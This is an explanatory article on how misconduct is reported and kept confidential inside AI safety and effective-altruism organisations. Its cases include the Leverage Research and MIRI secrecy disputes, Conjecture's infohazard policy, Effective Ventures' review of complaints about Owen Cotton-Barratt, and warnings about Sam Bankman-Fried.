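# Whistleblowing and the Sharing of Information About Conduct Inside AI Safety Research Organisations

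## Who learns of misconduct in AI safety organisations, and whom they can tell

AI safety researchers try to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm through misuse, accidents or the pursuit of goals their developers never intended. They sometimes learn that an employer has mistreated a colleague, or that an organisation has broken a promise to its donors or the public. They must then decide whom to tell, and whoever hears it must decide what to repeat. Some become whistleblowers, but more often people share the information privately, in a phone call before a hire or a conversation between housemates. Between 2021 and 2026, several disputes over such information at small nonprofits and at OpenAI became public, and the people involved still disagree about most of the facts.

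### A small field that shares money, offices and homes

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The headcounts are rough estimates based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and readers thought those for the large companies were too low. More than half of the technical groups listed had five people or fewer. In a group that small, a director who receives an anonymous complaint can often work out who sent it.

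The field includes small nonprofits, such as Redwood Research, and research institutes, some of them inside universities. External evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, independently test companies' models or review their safety claims. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have their own safety teams. A worried employee's position differs a good deal between these organisations. A frontier developer has a personnel department, lawyers and detailed contracts, while a five-person nonprofit may have a founder, a few staff and a board that the founder chose.

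Coefficient Giving funds much of the nonprofit side. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the funding platform Manifund, puts its 2025 grants at $409 million, against $60 million for Longview Philanthropy, the next largest funder. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good. Grantees also help to judge other grantees. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI lists among its backers Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and a fund that the frontier developers' industry body supports. In 2026 SFF asked a panel of nine outside organisations, including FAR.AI, for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants.

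Many of these people also work in the same building. Constellation, a shared workspace in downtown Berkeley, occupies five floors and receives between 200 and 400 people a day from nonprofits, universities, companies and government, according to its 2026 job advertisement *Facilities Coordinator / Facilities Specialist*. Constellation's chief executive, Nate Thomas, co-founded Redwood Research and chairs its board (Redwood Research, *Nate Thomas*).

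The personal ties go back to the field's early years. When Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with two OpenAI researchers who also advised the funder, Paul Christiano and Daniela's brother Dario. Dario Amodei now runs Anthropic. Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project. By late 2025 Christiano was head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre and was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Sources told Transformer that people generally handle such conflicts in good faith, but the publication judged that the ties at least create an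 appearance of conflicting interests. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

Julia Wise, then the community liaison at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), wrote in *Power dynamics between people in EA* (2022) that junior people correctly sense that senior ones are assessing them as future hires or grantees, so that "every lunch feels a bit like a job interview". Wise knew of two people who had each hired the other at different times. Couples find it hard to keep work confidential at dinner, where even a conspicuous silence can reveal something.

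People disagree about whether the overlap between work and private life does more harm than good. In 2023 seven women connected to effective altruism told TIME that they had experienced misconduct ranging from harassment to sexual assault, and they partly blamed this overlap. *In mild defence of the social/professional overlap in EA*, a post on the movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, argued that the overlap has strong benefits and probably supports more of the community than its critics notice, and that it is wrong to stop people from forming relationships they both want. The overlap also means that the person who could help with a complaint may be a friend, a partner or a grantee of the person it is about.

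### Mistreated people, broken commitments and dangerous secrets

Arguments about secrecy in this field often run together three kinds of information that call for different handling.

One kind of misconduct is mistreatment of people, such as harassment, threats, unpaid wages, or a manager punishing dissent. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Contact our team* gives an example, fictionalised from real events, in which an AI safety fellowship learned of serious misconduct by one fellow towards another and wanted advice on what to tell the other fellows. This kind of information is most useful to future colleagues, tenants and employees.

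Another kind of misconduct goes against an organisation's mission or its public commitments. A charity might spend a grant on something the donor never agreed to, or a developer might release a model before finishing the tests it had promised. Boards, funders, regulators and the public have a claim to know about such conduct, even if it harmed nobody inside the organisation.

Releasing some technical secrets could do harm, however honest the motive. Examples include a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone who has them run it), an unfixed security hole, and a pathogen recipe that a model produced during a test. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that institutions might need to keep some major breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse or accidents. It quoted a statement from that period in which OpenAI expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies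 private when there were safety concerns, but promised not to keep information private "for private benefit".

That promise is hard to check from outside. A former OpenAI employee, who asked for anonymity for fear of professional retaliation, told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed research papers before publication and commented mostly on how findings would look. This is one person's account. A company that handles dangerous technology does need some kind of review to hold back hazardous methods, but the same review can also hold back embarrassing results.

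A single document can contain both dangerous information and evidence of misconduct. Suppose an internal memo records that a model gave usable help with a biological weapon, and that managers released the model anyway. The details of that help are dangerous to share, but the release bears on whether the company kept its commitments, and a careful employee can report it without including those details. If the company then dismisses the employee, it will probably give the leak as the reason, while the employee will say it was retaliation for the warning. Outsiders seldom see enough of the memo to judge who is right.

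### Terms

A whistleblower is an insider who discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who could act on it, inside or outside the organisation. An engineer who tells the board or a newspaper that the company skipped a promised safety test is a whistleblower. Many people use the term only for those who report lawbreaking or threats to public health or safety. The broader sense suits this field better because much of the disputed conduct may have been legal.

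Retaliation is harm done to someone because they reported or criticised. A director who warns another employer against hiring a former researcher because the researcher complained about pay has retaliated, even though nobody has lost a job. The philosopher Eric Boot, in *Whistleblowing, ethics of* (2022), lists demotion, bullying, dismissal and even prison among the harms whistleblowers suffer, and asks whether speaking up at the risk of such harm can be a duty or goes beyond what duty requires.

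Two kinds of contract restrict what people may say. A non-disclosure agreement forbids revealing specified information, sometimes including the existence of the agreement. It could, for example, bar a departing researcher from describing the training method she worked on. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the other party, even with true or public information, so the same researcher could not write that managers had ignored her warnings, even if newspapers had already published the emails showing this. Such clauses often come with a severance package and frequently have no end date, according to IRMI's *nondisparagement clause*, an entry in an insurance publisher's glossary. They can also be broad. *What is a Non-Disparagement Clause*, by the law firm Jaburg Wilk, describes a US case in which a defendant argued that "disparage" was too vague to enforce. The court used the dictionary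 meaning, which includes lowering someone "in credit or esteem", something a true statement can also do.

UGA First Amendment Clinic's *Defamation Defense* defines defamation as a false statement of fact that harms the reputation of a person, business or organisation, and adds that defamation suits are a common way to silence legitimate criticism. An example is writing that a director stole grant money when the director did not. In the United States truth is an absolute defence, according to Digital Media Law Project's *What is a Defamatory Statement*, and a statement of pure opinion cannot be defamatory. Repeating somebody else's false statement can be defamatory even if the source is named, which affects everyone who passes on a warning they cannot check.

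### Where a concern can go

In November 2023 Wise listed the main options in an EA Forum post, *Resource on whistleblowing and other ways of escalating concerns*. The post does not cover practices at AI companies, so the list fits nonprofits best.

A manager or personnel officer is the closest person to report to and can often act fastest, by changing a policy or moving someone to another team. Talking to other junior staff first can show whether the problem affects more than one person. But an internal report may reach whoever caused the problem. Someone who had investigated corruption elsewhere told Wise that a corrupt organisation may welcome internal reports because they reveal whom to fire.

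The board can overrule or remove a chief executive, but its members usually hear about the organisation from the chief executive, and in a field this small they may also be the chief executive's friends or former colleagues. Wise suggests approaching a single board member or writing to the whole board. Writing to the whole board makes it harder for one member sympathetic to the chief executive to suppress the complaint, but more people learn who complained.

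A funder has leverage that staff lack, because it can ask questions, attach conditions to a grant or decline to renew it. Open Philanthropy offered several ways to raise concerns about its grantees. Funders can also act quickly. Manifund reports that in October 2026 SFF withdrew a grant recommendation three days after announcing it, over the recipient's public statements. The decision did not involve a private complaint. An employee who writes to a funder puts colleagues' salaries at risk as well as the director's, and may later need money from the same funder. On Wise's reading, whistleblower laws generally do not protect a person's chances of getting a grant or their standing in the community.

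Job boards and event organisers can limit an organisation's access to newcomers. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours sometimes declines to list posts at organisations it has heard concerns about, and the team behind the EA Global conferences may refuse an organisation a stand. This may spare a few people a bad job, but it does not change conditions inside the organisation. If the reason stays private, applicants who find the organisation another way will not learn of the concerns from it.

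The Community Health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) receives reports about people and organisations in the effective altruism community. It can give advice, speak to the person concerned, bar someone from CEA's own events or refer a complainant to lawyers or the police. The team asks people to report even small things, because several small reports may reveal a pattern. In its *Community health team confidentiality policy* (2024), the team warns that the more confidentiality a person wants, the fewer steps it can take. It may also break confidence where the law requires it or where someone is in serious danger, and it reported having done so once since 2015 because of serious danger. Complaints about people at Effective Ventures, the charity that housed CEA when the policy took effect, might go to that charity's lawyers and in some cases to the UK Charity Commission. Anyone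 unsure whether this applied to their complaint could first email an assistant a list of names, including decoys, and ask which of them worked there.

A regulator can demand documents and impose penalties, which no recipient inside the community can do. But it can act only on a suspected breach of a law within its remit, and a broken promise about safety testing may not qualify. The British charity Protect gives free, confidential advice and has written a guide for technology workers who are thinking of speaking up. The AI Whistleblower Initiative offers confidential conversations to people with concerns about AI.

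Going public, through a journalist or a post, reaches people that private channels would not. Several former employees can write together, which makes it harder to single one out. But going public is the hardest step to take back. The legal protection may be weaker than for a report to a regulator, as the safeguarding charity Thirtyone:eight warns, and the writer may face a defamation suit. The accused also has a lot to lose. A commenter under Wise's resource argued that one or two people willing to make repeated false allegations could ruin several reputations if investigators were naive.

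### What confidentiality protects and what it hides

Most of these routes depend on a confidentiality request, in which someone asks a listener not to repeat information, either before or after sharing it. There are good reasons to honour such a request. A junior researcher may say nothing without a promise of confidentiality. An accused person may be innocent, and a rumour is hard to withdraw. An organisation may have a legitimate plan, such as a merger or the repair of a security flaw, that early disclosure would wreck.

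The same promise stops people from comparing their experiences. Suppose three employees leave a nonprofit in successive years, each believing that the director cheated them over pay, and each tells one friend in confidence. Each may conclude that it was a personal misunderstanding. A fourth person, considering a job there, asks people who have worked with the organisation what it was like and hears nothing alarming.

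A central recipient can solve part of this. A person may ask the Community Health team to act only if others complain, and the team can then connect reports from people who never meet. If several people describe the same events and only some want secrecy, the team may use what the others have agreed to share. This works only if people report to the same place and the recipient is willing to act when the accused is a colleague or friend.

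Secrecy can also make a weak case look strong. If the details of an allegation would identify whoever complained, the accused cannot exercise a right of reply, which is the chance to see allegations and answer them before publication. A funder who hears from four people that a director is dishonest may have four independent witnesses, or one complaint that all four are repeating. If all four have asked the funder not to name them or repeat the details, the funder can do little to find out which.

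## Leverage Research and MIRI: former members break a silence in 2021

Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research, a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area, in 2011. It studied human psychology and hoped to use what it learned to improve the world. AI safety was never its main work, but its members moved in the same circles as the people building the field. Anders wrote on LessWrong, a discussion site where much early thinking about AI safety appeared, that he had visited the Singularity Institute in March 2011, taught at a rationality boot camp that summer, and taught as a guest at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) from 2012 to 2014. The Singularity Institute later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and in the years described here it did mathematical research on making advanced AI safe. CFAR ran workshops on clear thinking, and people moved between it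 and MIRI. Leverage also hosted the first effective altruism summits, in 2013 and 2014.

### How Leverage worked and how it broke up

Some of the psychology at Leverage came from Connection Theory, Anders's account of the mind. A practitioner charted someone's beliefs and goals, then used the chart to predict what the person would do if one of the beliefs changed. In Leverage's early years, Anders said the theory took up about 15% of the group's effort and that he thought it was false but possibly useful. Members used charting and related methods, which they called debugging, on one another.

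*Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, published under a pseudonym in September 2021, said that Leverage expected paid members to have sessions with a "trainer", who judged their performance at work and acted as something like a therapist. A member who complained about a trainer was therefore complaining about a manager who had heard their private fears. The author knew outsiders who said that charting, one of Leverage's techniques, had helped them greatly, but had also heard members say that it caused a dissociation they found hard to reverse. Leverage Research replied that the tools it planned to release, including basic charting, were generally safe, and invited anyone harmed by such methods to write to Leverage itself.

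The network had already dissolved in June 2019. It had included Paradigm Academy, a training organisation that the EA Forum's page on Leverage lists as Leverage's sister organisation. Leverage staff later said that the psychology research had brought up distressing material, that members seemed to affect one another badly without meaning to, and that conflict in the group grew until they closed the programme. A smaller Leverage Research continued under Anders and turned to studying early-stage science.

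### Zoe Curzi's account and the agreement not to talk

On 13 October 2021 Zoe Curzi, a former member of Leverage, published *My Experience with Leverage Research*. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, quoted long passages from it that month in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. Curzi listed the trauma symptoms she had after leaving. She alleged that trainers did deep psychological work with people they also lived with, relied on for friendship or made funding decisions about. She also alleged that members debugged those below them but never their superiors. She wrote that a supervisor had told her privately that Leverage's founder, Geoff Anders, might be the best philosopher who had ever lived, and that some members came to fear that others had planted harmful, even demonic, mental processes in them.

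Curzi also described an agreement that Leverage asked departing members to accept. Taylor called it an unofficial non-disclosure agreement, but because people promised not to talk badly of the organisation, it was closer to a non-disparagement agreement. Curzi did not sign. She wrote that Anders asked her at least three times, telling her each time that everyone else had signed, and that she took this as pressure. In the discussion that followed, a commenter reported speaking to another former member who had also been asked and refused. If both accounts are right, Anders was wrong that everyone else had signed, though he may have believed it. The agreement itself made it harder for the two members who had refused it to learn of each other.

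None of these accounts describes Leverage taking a former member to court over the agreement, and an unofficial promise may have had little legal force. Curzi gave other reasons for her silence. She wrote that Leverage had been very good at convincing her that she was wrong and that her feelings did not matter, and that it took her years to trust her own judgement again. She also cared about her former colleagues.

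Anonymity offered limited protection. On *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, the LessWrong page discussing her essay, someone who had spent a couple of months at Leverage in 2014 described trying for years to comment anonymously. After first commenting openly, the commenter was immediately told by email that Anders had already guessed one of their pseudonyms. The commenter then admitted using two pseudonyms and said that three other anonymous critics were different people with independent evidence, which readers could not otherwise have known.

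The visitor supported much of Curzi's account, including working weeks of about 80 hours, a belief that people could change their own psychology almost without limit, and a plan to become people like Elon Musk and take over the world. But the visitor did not encounter a non-disclosure agreement or hear any talk of demons. Another commenter recalled having to sign some kind of non-disclosure agreement as a client, before a first charting session. The two may have seen Leverage in different years or from different positions, so both accounts could be accurate.

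### The replies from Leverage, and Cathleen's request

Anders publicly apologised to Curzi. He wrote that something really bad had clearly happened to her, that it was "in some way my fault", and that his arrogance had led the group to dismiss ordinary advice and shut out the rest of society. He called the essay basically honest and said he did not plan to push back. He did not address her allegations one by one or mention the agreement in these comments.

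In April 2022 Leverage published the report of an inquiry into members' experiences. According to one reader's summary, three to five of about 45 people had extremely negative experiences. At least one former member said publicly that Leverage had both harmed and helped them, and had been clearly positive on balance. This testimony does not contradict Curzi's, because a trainer can treat one trainee badly and the others well. An academic commenting on Taylor's post warned that abuse usually falls on a few people while most colleagues see nothing wrong. The figures also come from Leverage's own inquiry, and the people who most feared Leverage had the most reason not to take part.

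Outsiders struggled to produce a fuller account. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, interviewed many people for a full account it planned to publish, but did not finish because of other work. A blogger showed Leverage a draft in December 2021 and received useful corrections, but gave up after the emails passed 10,000 words in three weeks. He published the draft as it stood only months later.

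Also in December 2021, a former member, Cathleen, published a long account. She later summarised it as describing harassment and ill will towards Leverage people from effective altruists and rationalists (the community around LessWrong), and false claims spread on their forums. She had left Leverage off her LinkedIn profile years earlier, and she asked readers to protect her identity and those of other former members.

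A dispute over that request followed. In 2019 an anonymous user of the EA Forum had posted the names of 13 people to support a suspicion that Paradigm was a front or secret replacement for Leverage. According to Cathleen's draft of the statement she wished the forum's moderators had made, the moderators removed the names in 2020, and the user put all 13 back a few days after her account appeared. By her account, the moderators then reviewed a new complaint and found no violation, but offered to ask him to encode the names so that a simple search would not find them. The user said that all the relevant information had come from LinkedIn. Cathleen answered that only two of the 13 profiles mentioned Leverage, and that some of the people had never worked there.

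Donors and recruits can fairly ask whether an organisation is carrying on under another name. But nobody needed a junior employee's full name to ask that, and the moderators had already explained how the comment could make its point without the names. Cathleen's request also made Leverage harder to check, since readers who do not know who worked there cannot easily ask them about it. Former members could have reduced this difficulty by talking privately to people with a reason to ask.

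### Taylor's account of secrecy at MIRI

Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. She wrote that she had kept quiet largely out of fear, and that she found it easier to speak after readers received Curzi's essay well. Her central claim was that most of what people considered bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR at about the same time.

According to Taylor, in early 2017 leaders at both organisations came to expect human-level AI much sooner than before, and MIRI became very secretive about its research. MIRI worried that its safety discoveries might also help someone build dangerous AI faster. It told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because an honest answer might reveal that a secret project existed. Researchers were to discuss their projects with an executive instead, who could connect people doing similar work. In 2018, after Taylor had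 left, MIRI announced that its research would be "nondisclosed by default", meaning that results would stay inside MIRI unless somebody decided to release them. The policy was meant to let researchers follow an idea without first working out whether it was safe to publish.

Taylor said the secrecy extended beyond algorithms to opinions. People discouraged her from publishing a blog post that estimated when AI would arrive, arguing that a real conversation about the date would bring it closer. Some told her she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract. Executives also discouraged her from revealing things that would harm the "brand" of MIRI and CFAR, a concern unrelated to dangerous technology. After people had encouraged her for more than a year to take seriously the idea that a blog post might help destroy the world, she came to believe she could destroy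 everything through subtle movements of her own mind.

In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic break, which she says involved psychedelic drugs, and spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She knew of at least three other psychiatric hospitalisations in the circle around MIRI and CFAR, but acknowledged that not everyone involved had worked for either organisation and that responsibility was hard to assign. When she mentioned possibly whistleblowing on MIRI, an acquaintance suggested she talk to Chelsea Manning, who had gone to prison for leaking US military files. Taylor had paranoid fantasies that a MIRI executive would have her killed. She says she would have bet strongly against it even then, but she did fear other kinds of retaliation. She also wrote that nobody had pressed her to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and that she did not regret choosing MIRI over a job at Google.

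### What colleagues and critics answered

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time of the post, replied under it. He believed Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but he recognised several of the conversations and felt she had misconstrued him. For instance, she had written that he often spoke of needing a plan to save the world, such as using a narrow AI to design nanotechnology for a human emulation. Soares said that this was only his best concrete idea, that he had no great confidence in it, and that by "we" he had meant humanity rather than MIRI. His reply did not mention the rule against asking colleagues about their work.

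Soares also worried that replying at all might make others think they could not criticise a former employer without the employer correcting them. He asked for suggestions on handling this. Taylor thanked him and linked to his comment in her post so that later readers would see both versions.

Someone who had spent six years at CFAR and then MIRI said that their experience was very different from Taylor's, but that this did not make hers false, because the two organisations were not uniform. Another commenter, who had long known both groups, thought that secrecy and fear of leaks had been drastically worse at Leverage. They had never heard of anyone at MIRI or CFAR being cut off from friends for carrying "bad objects" that might infect those friends, as had happened at Leverage. They agreed, however, that MIRI's leaders had underestimated the downsides of secrecy.

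In the most influential reply, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, attributed the cluster of psychoses mainly to the influence of Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI who had become its critic. Alexander said that he lacked hard evidence for parts of this. He later added that Vassar disputed it, and that the two of them agreed only that a cluster of related cases had occurred in one part of the community. Taylor answered in December in *Occupational Infohazards*. Her first post had fallen from above 200 points before Alexander's comment to 61, while the comment stood at 382, and she concluded that readers felt the comment had discredited her. Alexander may have been right that MIRI did not cause the illnesses, but that would not settle whether MIRI's rules made it harder for staff to speak, which depends on separate evidence.

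### Whether technical secrecy hides mistreatment

Taylor argues that people lose their freedom of speech once they cannot discuss the limits placed on it. A conversation that a LessWrong member described illustrates this. A researcher sat down to discuss secrecy with a friend and realised ten minutes later that he could not give his reasons, because those were secret too. A junior employee in the friend's position cannot tell whether the reasons are good. If a manager says that a complaint is dangerous to repeat, the employee has no practice in objecting.

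Taylor's case supports only part of this. Most of what she published in 2021 concerned conversations, moods and illnesses, and revealed no technical results. The research rules did not forbid her to describe how people had treated her. Fear and a moral worry about harming the cause seem to have kept her silent for four years, and the rules added to both. Some colleagues who worked under the same kind of secrecy report nothing similar.

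Leverage also complicates the argument. Its alleged silencing relied on an exit agreement, therapy with one's manager and loyalty to a small group, not on dangerous AI research. Technical secrecy and hidden mistreatment can each occur without the other. A more defensible claim is that technical secrecy makes complaints harder when nobody has written down what it covers, because anything from a training method to an embarrassing quarrel can then seem dangerous to disclose.

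### Conjecture's written policy

A written policy could fix that. In 2022 Conjecture, a London company founded to work on AI safety, published its internal rules on infohazards (information that could do harm by spreading). The rules cover only information that might speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, such as code that trains networks faster. Conjecture wrote that the policy is about "infohazards, not PR hazards, reputational hazards, etc." Under that definition, an executive could not properly have used infohazard secrecy to protect a brand, as Taylor says executives did at MIRI.

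The policy sorts projects into three levels. Anyone may know about a public project, named groups may know about a private one, and only listed individuals may know about a secret one. Every secret or private project has a document recording who has access. One coordinator, chief executive Connor Leahy, has access to everything. Conjecture justified the narrow lists by calculating that if each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is about 74%. At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. The calculation assumes that people leak independently of one another, but it is a reasonable argument for telling fewer people about a dangerous technique.

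Reporting misconduct under these rules is harder than the definition suggests. Suppose an engineer on a secret project wants to report that the project's leader humiliates staff. Although the humiliation is not an infohazard, members must treat all information "related" to a secret project as secret unless the access document lists it as shareable, and that could include who works on the project or what an argument was about. An employee who is unsure must ask the project leader, who in this case is the accused, or the coordinator, who is the chief executive. The engineer may also have little written evidence to show either of them, because under the policy people should share project information by word of mouth and keep it out of writing where possible.

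Conjecture asked staff to sign non-disclosure agreements that repeated the policy. Anyone who intentionally violated it, including senior leaders, would be dismissed immediately. The coordinator would decide whether a leak was intentional. If the coordinator was the suspect, the next executive in line would decide, and the company could bring in outside reviewers.

The policy promises that nobody will lose their job for raising a concern in good faith, unless they have shared infohazards in a particularly egregious way. It also acknowledges that keeping secrets from friends and colleagues takes an emotional toll. Two employees volunteered as confidants for anyone who would rather not go to senior management, but both worked for the company, and the policy names no outside recipient for reports of misconduct. Conjecture may have had a separate complaints procedure, but adding a sentence to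 the policy saying that staff may always report how people are treated, if they leave out technical details, would have spared the engineer from having to ask permission.

### Disclosing that an agreement exists

The commenter who thought secrecy was worse at Leverage than at MIRI had also accused Leverage of lying and of threatening people who might speak ill of it. The commenter apologised for not giving specific evidence, which would have broken explicit and implicit confidentiality agreements they now regretted making. They also mentioned non-disclosure agreements and legal threats by both Leverage and the Centre for Effective Altruism against other people, again without details, and told readers not to take such accusations at face value.

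Someone replied that confidentiality agreements often don't require people to keep the agreement itself secret, and proposed that people bound by one say so, name the other party, and ask to be released from it. The community would then at least learn who thinks they need this kind of protection.

This would change how others interpret silence. Suppose a funder asks six former employees about a nonprofit, and four say nothing bad. If two of those four also say they promised the director not to criticise the organisation, the funder knows to give their answers less weight, and can ask the director to release them from the promise before making a grant. A refusal would be informative, though it wouldn't prove wrongdoing.

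One drawback of the proposal is that people who publicly disclose an agreement with Leverage also reveal their connection to Leverage, the kind of connection Cathleen had asked others not to reveal about her and her colleagues. Telling a funder in private avoids most of this exposure. The proposal also fails where the contract forbids signers from mentioning the contract at all, as some exit agreements at AI companies later did.

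Not every confidentiality agreement is suspicious. Another commenter had signed one to protect donors' details at a monastery, and others to protect a friend's unreleased game. Saying only "I have signed something" could make an ordinary contract look sinister, so a useful disclosure would also say roughly what kind of information the contract covers. Conjecture's policy partly met this standard. It asked staff to be open about following a policy that hides things if someone asked them directly, but its list of best practices advised that it was usually easier and safer to avoid implying that any infohazards existed.

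## Effective Ventures and the reports its leaders received

Former members of Leverage and MIRI eventually published their accounts. Others in the same circles took their concerns to people they trusted at Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one British and one American, that were the legal home of much of the effective altruism movement. Its projects included the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income. The British charity was itself once called CEA, as Effective Ventures noted when the philosopher Will MacAskill, a founding trustee, left its board in September 2023. Because CEA was a project of Effective Ventures, its Community Health team legally worked for the Effective Ventures trustees.

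AI safety researchers had practical reasons to go to this team. Many of them attended CEA's conferences, and small nonprofits seldom had anyone whose job was to hear complaints. The team could also link reports from people at different employers. But it could not dismiss a researcher at MIRI, inspect a nonprofit's accounts or make anyone answer its questions. With outside groups, including the AI safety incubator Nonlinear, it relied on persuasion and its say over CEA's events.

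Two of the best-documented cases, however, concerned people who sat on the boards above the team, where somebody did have the power to act.

### The complaint about Owen Cotton-Barratt

Owen Cotton-Barratt was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford centre that studied threats to humanity's future, including AI. He began advising CEA's chief executive part time in 2017 and joined the board of the British charity in 2020. On 3 February 2023 TIME published a woman's account of an influential man in effective altruism, without naming either of them. She said he had arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview, that she was surprised to find she was expected to stay in his home, and that he made a sexual remark when she arrived. Later that month the four remaining trustees announced that the man was Cotton-Barratt (Zabel, Beckstead and colleagues, 2023). The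 events had happened more than five years earlier, and Julia Wise, CEA's community liaison, had known about them since 2021.

Cotton-Barratt confirmed that the passage was about him. He wrote that he and the woman had been friends who were experimenting with unusual frankness. He said he had suggested her as a candidate but had no part in the employer's decision. He did not claim that she had told the journalist anything inaccurate. He also wrote that he had far more power than he had noticed, and that it had been unreasonable to expect her to tell him she was uncomfortable. He counted four other occasions on which he had expressed attraction in a way he later regretted.

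In comments under the trustees' statement, Wise described what she had known. She first heard about a different situation from a third party. She asked the woman involved whether she wanted to talk but got no answer, so nearly everything Wise knew about it came from Cotton-Barratt. In 2021, the woman later quoted in TIME came to her. Wise told the woman about her own friendship with Cotton-Barratt, and they went ahead because neither could think of a better option.

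Following the woman's wishes, Wise talked to Cotton-Barratt about his behaviour and alerted several of his colleagues so that they could step in if it happened again. The researchers he mentored received an email inviting them to bring concerns to Wise. Cotton-Barratt apologised, and the woman wrote to Wise that she felt relieved. Wise's 2022 post on power dynamics drew partly on this case. Wise learned of another situation by asking a woman on a hunch. A few months before the TIME article, Cotton-Barratt told Wise that he had made another woman uncomfortable, but Wise did not contact her.

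The board as a whole heard none of this. The woman who complained in 2021 had not asked Wise to keep it from the trustees, and Wise did not think they had discussed doing so. In 2021 Wise told part of the story to Toby Ord, who then sat on the British board, but she told him in his role as Cotton-Barratt's colleague at FHI, and they talked about reducing the risk there. She also told some of it to Nicole Ross, who later became her manager and joined the American board. When a trustee holds several posts, telling that trustee is not the same as telling the board, and someone in Ord's position has to guess whether they may use in one job what they were told in confidence in another.

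On the day the article appeared, Wise told both boards that it described Cotton-Barratt. She did not identify the woman. Cotton-Barratt resigned on 11 February. A commenter asked whether anyone would have investigated him without the TIME article. Wise replied that she hoped she would eventually have realised there was more to do, including telling the board, but that she might not have. The woman had told Cotton-Barratt by email that she deliberately left out his name to draw attention to systemic problems.

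### What the outside review concluded

Effective Ventures hired the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills to examine Owen Cotton-Barratt's conduct and the Community Health team's response. The investigators spoke to him, Wise, Ross, Ord and several women, and read messages from the time. The two boards, with Ross recused, published their conclusions in 2024 as *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health*.

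The boards found that Cotton-Barratt had multiple times expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, and that several of them were upset. Some of this happened after Wise had told him that his behaviour was inappropriate. The boards also found that in at least one case he kept attempting contact after being asked to stop. They judged that he had caused substantial harm, some of which he should have foreseen, and barred him from Effective Ventures' activities for two years from his resignation.

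Cotton-Barratt replied that the findings gave a broadly accurate impression, that his actions had been wrong and harmful, and that he would keep to the restrictions. He told the boards that the finding about repeated contact confused him, and a commenter who had read his longer response said Cotton-Barratt had evidence in writing against it. Outsiders cannot settle the point because only the boards and their lawyers saw the full report. Several interviewees had asked for anonymity, so the boards withheld much of the evidence and advised readers to give the findings less weight than they would if they could see the details.

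The boards also found that the Community Health team had made important but unintentional mistakes. According to Effective Ventures, the team had no formal way to hand a case to someone else when a caseworker was friends with the accused, and no clear policy on when to tell the board. Few people could check Wise's decisions, and the team had not tried hard enough to get more information from at least one of the women. The boards had no clear evidence that the friendship biased Wise, but thought it damaged the credibility of her investigation. They considered suspending or dismissing staff but decided against it.

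The boards ordered the team to write policies on conflicts of interest and on escalation, which both charities' lawyers had to approve. They also began asking the team about candidates before appointing trustees. The same check in 2020 might not have stopped Cotton-Barratt's appointment, because the woman in the TIME article did not speak to Wise until 2021.

### What people leaving Alameda reported

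Five years before Cotton-Barratt resigned, people leaving the trading firm Alameda Research took a different kind of warning directly to senior figures in effective altruism. Sam Bankman-Fried and Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of CEA, had started the firm in late 2017 to trade cryptocurrency and give away much of the profit. Most of its early staff came from the movement.

In April 2018 Mac Aulay and three other executives offered to buy Bankman-Fried out and said they would leave if he stayed, according to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023). He refused, and they left along with about half of the 30 employees. A planning document for the confrontation, which TIME reviewed, listed accusations that he had dismissed calls for stronger accounting, misreported numbers and failed to tell investors about poor results.

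Four people with knowledge of the discussions told TIME that Mac Aulay and others warned three leaders about Bankman-Fried in the weeks before the confrontation and the months after it. The leaders were MacAskill, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later sat on the boards of Effective Ventures. Sources said Mac Aulay told the leaders that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, had manoeuvred to own the whole company after promising otherwise, and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates.

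It is less clear what the three thought of the warnings. In emails that TIME reviewed, somebody wrote that MacAskill had dismissed worries about Bankman-Fried's trustworthiness as "rumor". Naia Bouscal, a software engineer who had left Alameda, told TIME that MacAskill treated the matter as one person's word against another's. Bouscal was a close friend of Mac Aulay's and spoke to her right after one of Mac Aulay's calls with MacAskill. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions while an investigation was under way, Karnofsky did not respond, and Bankman-Fried declined through a lawyer.

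Bankman-Fried was also on CEA's board. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) reported on the dispute shortly after his business collapsed, and TIME later saw emails in which leaders discussed whether he should stay on the board. He left the board in 2019, and CEA did not tell TIME why.

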